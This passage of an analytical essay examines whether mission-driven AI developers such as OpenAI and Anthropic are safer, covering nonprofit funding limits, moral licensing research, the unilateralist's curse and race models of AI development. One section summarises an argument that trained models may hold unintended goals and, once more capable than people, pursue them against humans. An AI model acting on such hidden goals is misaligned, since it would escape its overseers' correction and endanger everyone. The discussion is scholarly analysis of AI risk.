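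This weakens the comparison between OpenAI and the Danish foundations that McDonnell and Rozenshtein pointed to. The foundations' success shows that a foundation can control a large business for a long time, but not that it can do so while telling investors to give up money for the public's safety. OpenAI's Foundation does resemble Novo Nordisk's in one respect, since both depend on their shares for the money they give away. The more OpenAI's Foundation thinks of itself as a grant-maker, the less useful it will be as a guardian, though it will get on better with investors.

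Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia avoid the conflict because they have no outside investors. Patagonia's founding family owned the whole clothing company until 2022, when it gave all the voting shares to a trust and the rest to a non-profit. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot simply copy this, because other people already own most of their shares and would expect payment for them.

### AI developers without investors

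Some AI developers have never sold shares. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, turned down a venture capitalist who offered to raise $100 million if it gave up its charitable status. EleutherAI's annual budget was under $3 million when The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported on it in February 2025. Its head, Stella Biderman, says potential donors now ask how they can know the group won't "pull an OpenAI".

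The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is larger. Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, started it in 2014 and later gave it $125 million. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched a newer example, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop safer kinds of AI, with about $30 million from donors.

These sums are small compared with the cost of frontier AI. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020. By early 2025 it had spent more than $100 million on training its latest model, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. That is over 30 years of EleutherAI's entire budget. Allen's gift would have paid for training roughly one such model, and LawZero's initial funding for less than a third of one. The gap has almost certainly widened since, given the size of Anthropic's computing commitments.

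EleutherAI and Ai2 have responded by doing different work. EleutherAI began as an attempt to build an open alternative to GPT-3, but it no longer tries to build the largest open models. It now studies how AI systems make decisions and maintains training data that other researchers use. Ai2 still releases open models but also makes tools for detecting illegal fishing and tracking wildlife. Mike Kubzansky, who runs the Omidyar Network, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that charities "can't play on the capital expenditure turf" but can still make a difference elsewhere.

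A developer without investors still faces financial pressure. Two AI companies, Hugging Face and Stability AI, have helped to fund EleutherAI, and it loses staff to larger developers that pay three or four times as much. But a mission does make hiring cheaper. When OpenAI was still a non-profit, Greg Brockman invited ten leading researchers to join for a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted.

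Donations are unlikely to fund a frontier developer. OpenAI received about $137 million in donations in its first four years, barely enough to train one leading model at early 2025 prices. Even if the OpenAI Foundation could sell everything it held at the end of 2025, it would raise only about a fifth of what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing. Most of the Foundation's wealth exists only because investors think OpenAI will be very profitable.

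Cheaper training might help mission guardians withstand investors by reducing the need for outside money. DeepSeek said it spent only about $6 million training the model that made it famous in early 2025, an amount some non-profits could afford. But that figure covers only training costs, and DeepSeek has since taken money from outside investors.

Sales look more promising, since Anthropic already takes in more cash than it spends, according to Mowshowitz's figures. Such a developer could pay for its next models from its income and stop selling shares, so its guardians would no longer have to worry about the next funding round, although its existing shareholders would remain. The guardians would still need chips and researchers, and they would have more freedom to delay a model if the chip suppliers and researchers did not also own shares.

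## The objection that good intentions lead to overconfidence

A developer that funded itself and had no investors to answer to could still release a dangerous model because its leaders sincerely believed it was safe. Some critics of OpenAI and Anthropic argue that a mission makes this mistake more likely, because people who think they are protecting humanity may find it hard to recognise that they could endanger it.

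### Hubris, greed and honest error

Hubris is excessive confidence in one's own judgement or virtue, combined with a readiness to decide for others. Someone who merely overrates their chess does little harm. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious stranger decides for another person, but may be judging their skill correctly.

Suppose an outside tester warns four developers that their new models could help someone make a dangerous virus, and all four release them anyway. The first believes the tester but wants the revenue, which is greed. The second spends a month repeating the tests and gets a reassuring result because of a fault nobody could have spotted, which is an honest error. The third finds a real flaw in the tester's method and asks another tester to confirm it, so its confidence is justified. The leaders of the fourth don't check, because they assume that people who care about safety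 as much as they do would have noticed a problem. This is hubris, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

The objection to mission-driven developers runs roughly as follows:

1. People who are sure of their good purpose tend to discount contrary evidence, accept fewer checks and take risks that they would condemn in others.
2. The leaders and staff of mission-driven developers are unusually sure of their good purpose.
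3. Mistakes in building frontier AI could hurt huge numbers of people who never agreed to the risk.
4. So a mission gives a developer an extra way to go wrong, and is a poor reason to trust it with frontier AI.

Some critics draw the stronger conclusion that mission-driven developers are more dangerous than profit-seeking ones. To support this, they would have to show that a mission increases overconfidence more than it increases care. Both this conclusion and the weaker one depend heavily on the first premise, which is a psychological claim that researchers can test.

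### Moral licensing

Moral licensing is the tendency of people who have just done something good to feel freer to do something bad. In a 2001 experiment, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller gave some participants a chance to reject sexist statements, and those participants were then more willing than others to say that a job suited a man better than a woman. If this happens at AI developers, an executive who has just funded a large safety project may feel entitled to skip a test.

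Psychologists usually report the size of such an effect as the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread within a group. Donnelly (2024) reports an average of 0.31 from a 2015 meta-analysis of 91 studies with 7,397 participants. With an effect of that size, if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had done the good deed would behave worse about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no licensing.

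Even this modest figure is probably too high. The studies averaged about 81 participants each, but a study needs about 330 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31. Small studies that find no effect often go unpublished, and the published studies did show larger effects than the unpublished ones. Later researchers used two methods to correct for this. One gave an effect of −0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the other gave 0.18. They suspected that the first was too low and the second too high.

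Attempts to repeat the classic experiments have had mixed results. Donnelly notes that Many Labs 3, in which many laboratories ran the same studies, confirmed Monin and Miller's finding but with a smaller effect. In another famous experiment, people who wrote about themselves in flattering words then gave less to charity, but three replications with larger samples found no such effect.

In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues offer a reason why the results vary so much. Across 115 experiments with 21,770 people, the effect was 0.65 when participants were being watched and 0.13 when they were not. This suggests that licensing has more to do with reputation than with conscience. A good deed reassures onlookers, so the person can get away with more in front of them. For AI developers, the worry would be more that a reputation for virtue makes outsiders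 slower to object than that staff privately feel virtuous.

*Moral licensing* (Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch, 2017) found that the licensing effect differs between cultures, and Donnelly summarises the result as stronger licensing in Western samples. But licensing experiments mostly involve individuals doing small things minutes after a good deed, so they are weak evidence about a board that spends months deciding whether to release a model.

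### The halo effect in charities

Research on charities comes closer to the case of AI developers, because it is about organisations with a mission. Isabel de Bruin Cardoso of the Rotterdam School of Management and her co-authors use the term "NGO halo effect" for the way that staff who idealise their charity can end up behaving badly. They describe three routes:

- Moral justification: the cause is so important that it excuses the act.
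- Moral superiority: our values are better than other people's, so their rules need not bind us.
- Moral naivety: good people work here, so nobody needs to check on them.

*How Moral Goodness Drives Unethical Behavior* draws on interviews with 34 charity staff and volunteers, who described 151 cases of unethical behaviour. It links 92% of the cases to the halo effect. Moral justification, which is what people usually have in mind when they worry about zealots, accounts for only 22 of those 92 percentage points. Superiority and naivety account for the other 70.

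If AI developers are similar, the typical failure would be a missing check, not a decision to sacrifice a few people for the many. An engineer at a company full of people who worry about AI risk might assume somebody else had already looked at a strange test result.

The 92% figure needs some caution because the researchers had developed the halo theory before they classified the cases, and they interviewed nobody at ordinary businesses. Bank employees also assume that their colleagues are honest, and salespeople find excuses for what they do. Without a comparison group, the interviews can show that idealism sometimes goes wrong, but not that idealists behave worse than other people.

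In a 2023 survey, 256 charity employees strongly believed their cause to be "sacred" and "extraordinarily important" (Rotterdam School of Management, *New research reveals how charities’ moral goodness is associated with their unethical behaviour*). *How the 'NGO Halo' Increases Risk of Unethical Practices* (De Bruin Cardoso, Meyer and Kaptein, 2025) concludes that such idealisation contributes to unethical behaviour that staff then justify. Someone who has already broken a rule could also start to think of the cause as sacred to justify it.

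### The unilateralist's curse

Well-meaning people can do harm as a group even if none of them is arrogant. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show this with a simple model in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose that several developers, who all care only about the common good, could each release a new kind of AI model, and that one release is enough to put the technology in everyone's hands. The release would do more harm than good, but nobody knows this. Each developer estimates the net benefit, with some random error, and goes ahead only if its estimate is positive.

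Call the number of developers *n*, and let *p* be the chance that a given developer wrongly judges the release to be worthwhile. The chance that this developer holds back is then 1 − *p*. If the errors are independent, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

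If each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of being wrong (*p* = 0.1, *n* = 5), the chance that at least one is wrong, and the group therefore fails, is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With ten developers, it rises to 65%.

The same thing happens at auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

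The size of *p* depends on how bad the release is compared with the typical error. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has about a 16% chance of getting it wrong, and a group of four has roughly a 50% chance. If the true value were −3, even a group of five would go wrong less than 1% of the time, because errors that large are rare. That would be reassuring if people's estimates of the danger from AI were usually close to the truth, but if the typical error were also three times as large, the chance of a mistake would be as high as in the first example.

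The 41% figure also depends on the developers' errors being independent. But many AI researchers have worked together, read the same papers and use similar tests. The next table shows the results if the five developers sometimes all make one shared judgement. It also shows the results if they follow a majority vote.

| How often the developers share one judgement | Chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead | Chance that a majority wrongly votes to go ahead |
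|---|---|---|
| Never | 41% | 1% |
| Half the time | 25% | 5% |
| Always | 10% | 10% |

Shared errors make the unilateralist's curse less severe, because five developers who think alike are little more dangerous than one. But they also make it harder to fix, because consulting colleagues at other companies achieves nothing when everyone makes the same mistake. When errors are independent, a vote almost eliminates the problem.

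A vote among developers is also biased towards going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to undertake a project only because they judged it a bad idea, and such a vote leaves them out. In AI, they would include researchers who refused to join a developer because they thought the work too dangerous.

The curse can arise without hubris, but humility is one way to escape it. A developer about to go ahead can imagine that the other four considered the same question and held back. The most likely explanation would be that its own estimate is the most optimistic of the five. In another of the paper's examples, an agent should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, and above 1 when there are four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse is not a problem for all agents, since rational ones allow for it. People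 who never make this adjustment treat their own judgement as better than everyone else's, which is close to the definition of hubris.

The strongest case against deferring to others comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more generally. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks may have done more good than harm overall, though they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures.

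Another reason the model fits AI developers imperfectly is that it assumes a project has the same value whoever undertakes it. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected somebody to build powerful AI with or without them, and they thought it mattered a great deal who did. These beliefs explain why they did not treat other people's caution as a reason to hold back, but whether an extra competitor raises or lowers the total risk is a separate question.

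### Fear of DeepMind

In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might lead to an explosion of unprecedented power. At first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's atomic project. Bostrom and colleagues add that he later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat.

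On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Elon Musk. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI and wrote that, in that case, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection made public mainly through Musk's lawsuit, which he lost in May 2026.

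A month later, Altman suggested that five people should govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. They would use the technology for the good of the world, and where it wasn't obvious what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide". This is a clear example of readiness to decide for others. But it was a first sketch in a private email, and Altman had also promised that the project would obey and "aggressively support" all regulation. By November he wanted bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released a technology that might endanger humanity.

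Google owned DeepMind, the London developer led by Demis Hassabis. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In another email that month, which OpenAI (2024) also published, he guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He added that he had found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors".

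That may be a sensible rule for a carmaker, but if every AI developer follows it, each will think the others are closer to success than they are, and all will hurry.

Nando de Freitas, a DeepMind researcher who reported to Hassabis, called most of the emails' claims about the company "absolute rubbish", according to The Decoder. He said that DeepMind's researchers were simply scientists trying to do good, and that Musk and OpenAI's leaders had abused their openness. De Freitas is not a neutral witness, but neither was Musk, who was trying to recruit from the same small group of researchers.

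OpenAI's founders expressed a good deal of moral confidence in the emails. On the day of OpenAI's launch, Musk told the staff that "we have right on our side and that counts for a lot". In January 2018 Greg Brockman wrote that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground". The founders also made two predictions about safety and robustness that did not come true. Brockman thought at the time that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Six months earlier, Ilya Sutskever had promised that by the end of August 2017 his team would "completely solve" adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model.

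These forecasts were bad, but that doesn't show that the mission was the cause. Sutskever was just as optimistic about matters with no moral content, such as robotics, which he expected researchers to solve completely by 2020. Musk, by contrast, was too pessimistic. PC Gamer reports that in December 2018, after leaving the board, he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google at "0%" unless it changed dramatically.

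The founders could also listen to criticism. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that publishing everything might make AI more dangerous. Sutskever replied within the hour, agreeing that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building powerful AI. But he called sharing everything the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. The public learned much later than his colleagues that he considered full openness temporary.

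In September 2017, Musk wanted control of a planned for-profit company. Sutskever and Brockman told him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that creating a structure in which he could become the dictator was a bad idea. They admitted that they had nearly agreed anyway. They had let the prospect of financial returns influence them, and they had not thought seriously about what success would mean because doing so had seemed "so hubristic", a modesty that made them careless about power. They caught the mistake only because they were willing to lose their main donor.

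### Distrust of OpenAI

Anthropic's founders knew the people they distrusted much better. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin trace the quarrel over several years in a Wall Street Journal account carried by To Vima. In 2017 Brockman suggested that OpenAI could sell AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI, thought that selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason, and considered quitting. He later learned that a promise Altman had made him about who would run OpenAI seemed to conflict with one Altman had made to Brockman and Sutskever.

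Some of the quarrels had little to do with safety. Amodei felt that colleagues gave him too little credit, and was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. He refused to let Brockman join the project that led to ChatGPT's underlying technology. When Altman asked him to stay in late 2020, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman.

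Amodei says he left OpenAI mainly because of distrust. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, he said that he and OpenAI's leaders had disagreed about safety, but "that alone is not sufficient to leave". He found it hard to stay because he felt that people were dishonest and "not in it for the reasons that they say". He was blunter in his private notes. Pixel Envy's *The New Yorker Profiles Sam Altman* quotes one: "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

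Other colleagues had similar doubts. Mira Murati told staff in 2023 that she was not comfortable with Altman leading them to AGI, and Sutskever said Altman should not have "the finger on the button", according to Fortune (2025). The New Yorker's reporters found many alleged deceptions in Sutskever's and Amodei's documents, each of which someone might have dismissed on its own, but no single conclusive piece of evidence.

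Even if Amodei was entirely right about Altman, it would follow only that OpenAI needed a new chief executive or stronger outside control. To justify building the same technology himself, Amodei also needed to believe that his own team would do it more safely, would stay trustworthy under the same pressures, and would not simply make everyone go faster. Distrust of a rival is not evidence for any of these beliefs, though it may make them feel more obvious.

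Altman and Musk didn't trust Google, so they started OpenAI. Amodei and his colleagues didn't trust Altman, so they started Anthropic. Musk fell out with OpenAI and started xAI. Each founder may have been right about the others. But under the unilateralist's curse, the risk that someone goes ahead mistakenly grows with the number of people who can act alone, and everyone who trusts nobody else to do the job adds to that number.

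By 2026 the founders were competing through their claims to virtue. Hagey and Jin report that people at Anthropic described the company as the "healthy alternative", and that Amodei had compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), however, concluded from Altman's testimony that nobody who runs an AI company can easily pose as more virtuous than the others.

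### Two kinds of critic

The journalist Karen Hao thought OpenAI's founders were "the good guys" when she began covering the company in 2019, according to the publisher's introduction to *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*. In *Empire of AI* (2025), she argues that the company's mission may have begun sincerely but became a way to gather talent, money and computing power, and to dismiss people who objected. This was possible partly because nobody can say exactly what it would mean for AGI to benefit all of humanity, which lets the company's leaders reinterpret the phrase to suit their next plans.

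Hao compares the AI industry to colonial empires, which took land and labour while claiming to civilise people. She told Big Think that many Silicon Valley companies cultivate a "mission-driven ethos", but that OpenAI "took it to a different level". She thinks its founders had an egotistical motive as well as an idealistic one. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, she says "quasi-religious movements" have grown up around the technology.

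Hao's argument is strongest on the vagueness of the mission, since a purpose that rules nothing out cannot restrain anybody. Her comparison with empires is less useful for deciding whether idealism is to blame, because an ordinary company with the same customers and the same demand for computing power would use as much electricity and hire the same low-paid workers to label data. Hao could reply that without the mission, investors and governments would have asked harder questions and the company she describes would never have grown so large.

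Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, have a different complaint. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if any group builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, with anything like today's methods, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

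1. Developers grow AI models more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model behaves well, and nobody knows how to read its goals from the numbers.
2. A model that behaves well in training may therefore have goals that its developers never intended.
3. If such a model became much more capable than people, it could pursue those goals at their expense, and they would get no second chance to correct the mistake.

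On this view, a developer's kindness hardly matters, because developers have no reliable way to instil it in the model. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to alchemists, who could be sincere and hard-working and still not know enough to see that their plans were hopeless.

The argument is weakest in moving from "may" to near-certain death. Developers can study weaker models and fix some of their faults before building stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the lessons may not carry over, because a weak model cannot do the things that would make a strong one dangerous. If that is true, it counts against every developer equally, including one that cares only about money but still wants to survive.

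Hao regards fervent belief in AI catastrophe as part of the same quasi-religious culture as belief in an AI utopia, while the two authors think the developers take catastrophe far too lightly. All three are also very sure that they are working for the public good. If such certainty leads people to discount contrary evidence, it should affect critics as well as founders.

### Replies to the objection

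Profit-seekers are overconfident too. According to a journalist's message in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, Mark Zuckerberg dismissed Musk's fears about AI as "hysterical" in 2016 and said that machines would always be subservient "unless we really mess something up". Auction bidders who only want to make money still suffer from the winner's curse. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, partly for the hunting, and reportedly said that a few "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

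This reply refutes the strong version of the objection unless someone can show that a mission makes overconfidence worse, which neither the licensing experiments nor the charity interviews do. It does not refute the weaker version, because if idealists are about as overconfident as everyone else, their idealism still doesn't protect them.

A second reply is that people who fear a technology handle it more carefully. Someone who thinks a model might help start an epidemic is more likely to test for that than someone who finds the idea ridiculous. Brockman wrote in the same 2018 email that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI would not destroy the world in a race to the finish. A company that cared only about income would have had less reason to think about that risk.

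But people can fear a technology and still trust themselves with it. In his interview with Chang, Amodei stood by an estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that civilisation will collapse, and argued that Anthropic lowers the risk more than it raises it. The first belief makes him cautious about AI in general, but hubris would distort the second, and fear does nothing to correct that. Fear can even make things worse if it is mainly fear of what a rival will do, as Rotblat found.

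The third reply is that other people can correct a developer's misjudgements. de Bruin Cardoso recommends that charities balance trust with codes of conduct and procedures for whistleblowers. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asks whether anyone would want Altman to decide alone whether to release a model that might enable a massive biological attack. Marcus wants outside review, and his question also applies to a chief executive he trusts.

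This is the best reply, but it depends on whether the developer can remove the check. Suppose an outside evaluator would catch 80% of the wrongful releases in the example with five developers. If all five must obey the evaluator, each one's chance of a wrongful release falls from 10% to 2%, and the chance that at least one of them makes one falls from 41% to about 10%. If one of the five can ignore the evaluator, the group's chance is about 17%. If every developer can ignore it when they feel sure, the chance may return to 41%, because a developer about to make this mistake always feels sure.

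By this standard, California's agreement with OpenAI is a stronger answer to the overconfidence objection than Anthropic's scaling policy, because neither side can end the agreement alone, whereas a company can rewrite its own policy. But the agreement leaves most safety judgements to the Foundation's own committee. An evaluator that a developer hires and can dismiss gives useful information to leaders who want to hear bad news, but does much less to restrain leaders who don't.

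Voluntary restraint can work for a time. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in California the following February, where they agreed on guidelines. Bostrom and colleagues cite this as an escape from the unilateralist's curse. Restraint was easier for the microbiologists than it is for AI developers, because they didn't have investors waiting or hundreds of billions of dollars in computing bills to pay.

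Binding national law would be harder to escape than a voluntary pause, but it would shift part of the problem from developers to governments. If each country decides for itself whether to allow a dangerous kind of model, the government least worried about the risk is the most likely to permit it. The number of independent decision-makers, *n*, then becomes the number of countries that can build such a model.

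## The argument that someone worse would build it otherwise

As long as no law limits who may build frontier AI, a developer that stays out leaves the work to others. OpenAI and Anthropic have defended their work by arguing that others would do it worse. This defence is counterfactual because it compares what happens if the developer takes part with what would happen if it did not.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its models to have, Askell and Carlsmith describe the company's work as "a calculated bet". They argue that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", safety-focused developers should be at the frontier rather than leave it to less careful ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic could reduce the risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". OpenAI's 2018 charter held that the organisation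 "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not do enough to shape AI's effects on society. Altman had told Musk in 2015 that it would be good for someone other than Google to build powerful AI first.

Spelled out, the defence runs roughly like this:

1. Somebody will build frontier AI whether or not this developer takes part.
2. A careful developer at the frontier makes a good outcome more likely, because it may get there first or because its rivals may copy its methods.
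3. Its presence does not make the race so much faster or more reckless that the benefit disappears.
4. So the world is safer if a careful developer takes part.
5. If taking part makes the world safer, it is permissible, and staying out may even be wrong.

A careful company that wanted only money could also take these steps, so motive matters here only as evidence that a developer will stay careful.

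The defence also gives a developer a reason never to fall behind. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit research group, told TIME in 2024 that Anthropic's "overwhelming priority" was to keep up at the frontier. If a developer can do good only at the frontier, almost any deal that keeps it there will look justified, including deals with the investors and suppliers who make it harder for its mission guardians to do their job.

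### Whether AI is coming anyway

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that one developer pausing alone would only change who leads the field (Quartz, 2026). That is probably true, but every leading developer could make the same argument about itself, and AI would not necessarily arrive on the same schedule if they all paused.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each get 3 if both go slowly and 1 if both rush, while one that rushes alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and get 1 instead of 3. Each is right that "the other one will do it anyway", but both do badly because they act on that argument.

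Unlike the prisoners in the puzzle, AI developers can talk to each other, and they can ask a government to bind them all. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). They asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary. One OpenAI signatory, Leo Gao, went further and said people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. Signing a statement is much easier than slowing down, but the signatories are the people who would build the AI, and they evidently don't think the pace is fixed.

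China is the harder case. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues instead in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to reach an international agreement. Under this proposal, American developers would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

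Much of this disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to build such systems safely. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks many years are necessary. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so in Lifland's view a slowdown in one country can't be enough. A careful American developer with a modest lead could use it to greatly reduce the risk if Amodei is right, but would lose that lead before solving the problem if Lifland is.

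Even Lifland's plan allows a version of the counterfactual defence, since somebody would have to do the slow building if negotiations failed. But it rules out relying on that defence before anyone has tried to negotiate. A developer that opposed a workable agreement could hardly argue that AI was coming anyway, because its opposition would have helped make that true.

### A model of the race

If AI is coming, whether an extra developer makes things safer depends on how the others respond. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this.

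In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works well with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The most capable team usually wins when *μ* is large, but when *μ* is small a team can greatly improve its chances by taking fewer precautions.

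A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Start with the case where nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning goes up by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than letting a rival win. On the other side, the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now faces the extra danger. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the loss are equal, so that *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

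*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if the formula comes to more than 1. With *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is as follows:

| Number of teams | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win. Only the danger from its own AI deters a team, and a team that will probably lose has less reason to worry about that danger.

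Since the formula multiplies *e* by *n*, a new team can offset the risk it adds by making all the teams less hostile to each other. If a third team joins two others, enmity has to fall by more than a third before the race becomes safer than it was. OpenAI's charter promised that if another careful, well-intentioned project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. That would lower both the number of teams and the enmity between them. But OpenAI's founders feared DeepMind and Anthropic's founders distrusted Altman, so both companies began in circumstances more likely to raise enmity than to lower it.

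The race also becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and *μ* = 2, both teams choose complete safety if neither knows its own or the other's capability. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up. If each also knows the other's, the chance is 42%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. AI developers publish test results for each new model, so their situation is probably closer to the last case than to the first.

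The one exception is that extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. With an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. At *μ* = 1, the chance instead rises from 56% to 72%.

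Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same preferences, so their model does not include the careful developer of the counterfactual defence, but one can be added. If two ordinary teams have an enmity of 1 and *μ* = 1.5, and know nothing about anyone's capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%. If a third team of the same average ability joins and insists on complete safety whatever happens, the two ordinary teams, weighing gains and losses as before, cut their safety to about 0.64. The careful team wins about 15% of the time, and the total chance of disaster rises to 31%.

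That is much better than the 50% if the third team were like the others, but still worse than if the careful team had not joined. The result depends on the enmity, *e*. If we halve both *e* and *μ*, so that the two ordinary teams again start at 25%, the careful team's arrival lowers the total slightly, to 24%, because the ordinary teams now mind losing less, especially to a team whose AI is sure to work.

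So even an undoubtedly careful developer can do harm by joining if its rivals are hostile enough. But the model leaves out what Amodei cares about most, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic tries to show that responsible practices are possible, publishes its safety methods so that others can use them, and attracts staff who want to work that way. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. In the model, developers can't copy a rival's precautions, and every precaution slows a developer down. Real customers also pay for reliability, so some safety work helps a developer win.

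Amodei says the Race to the Top works best for the company in front, but he concedes his opponents' point that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He still thinks Anthropic's record shows that the strategy has been worth it.

*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by Han, Pereira and colleagues, relaxes other assumptions and models a population of developers over time. They find that when one developer could achieve supremacy soon, those who ignore safety tend to win, which harms society. When supremacy is a long way off, society would do better under some conditions if developers took more risks. A careful entrant should therefore worry more about provoking its rivals late in the race than early.

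### A worked example

Some invented figures make it easier to see how much the rivals' response matters. Suppose careless developers are going to build a very powerful AI, and there is a 20% chance that it will cause a catastrophe. A careful developer could build the same thing with a 5% chance of catastrophe. If it joins, it will get there first a third of the time. The total risk is then

(2/3 × 20%) + (1/3 × 5%) = 15%.

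By joining, the careful developer removes a quarter of the danger, which is an enormous benefit if the catastrophe would kill millions of people. But this assumes that the careless developers carry on exactly as before.

| What happens | Careless developers' risk | Careful developer's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The careful developer stays out | 20% | – | 20% |
| It joins, and nobody else changes | 20% | 5% | 15% |
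| It joins, and the others copy some of its methods | 17% | 5% | 13% |
| It joins, and the others hurry | 27.5% | 5% | 20% |
| It joins, the others hurry a little, and it cuts corners to keep up | 24% | 10% | 19.3% |

The careless developers still win two races out of three, so each extra point of risk on their side adds two-thirds of a point to the total. An increase of 7.5 points therefore cancels the whole benefit. In the last row, neither change looks dramatic, and the careful developer could truthfully say it was less than half as dangerous as its rivals, but it would have removed less than one point of risk out of 20.

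The break-even point also falls if the careful developer seldom wins. If it wins only one time in ten, joining lowers the total to 18.5%, and its rivals need only reach about 21.7% to cancel the gain. But a developer that never won could still do a lot of good if the others copied it.

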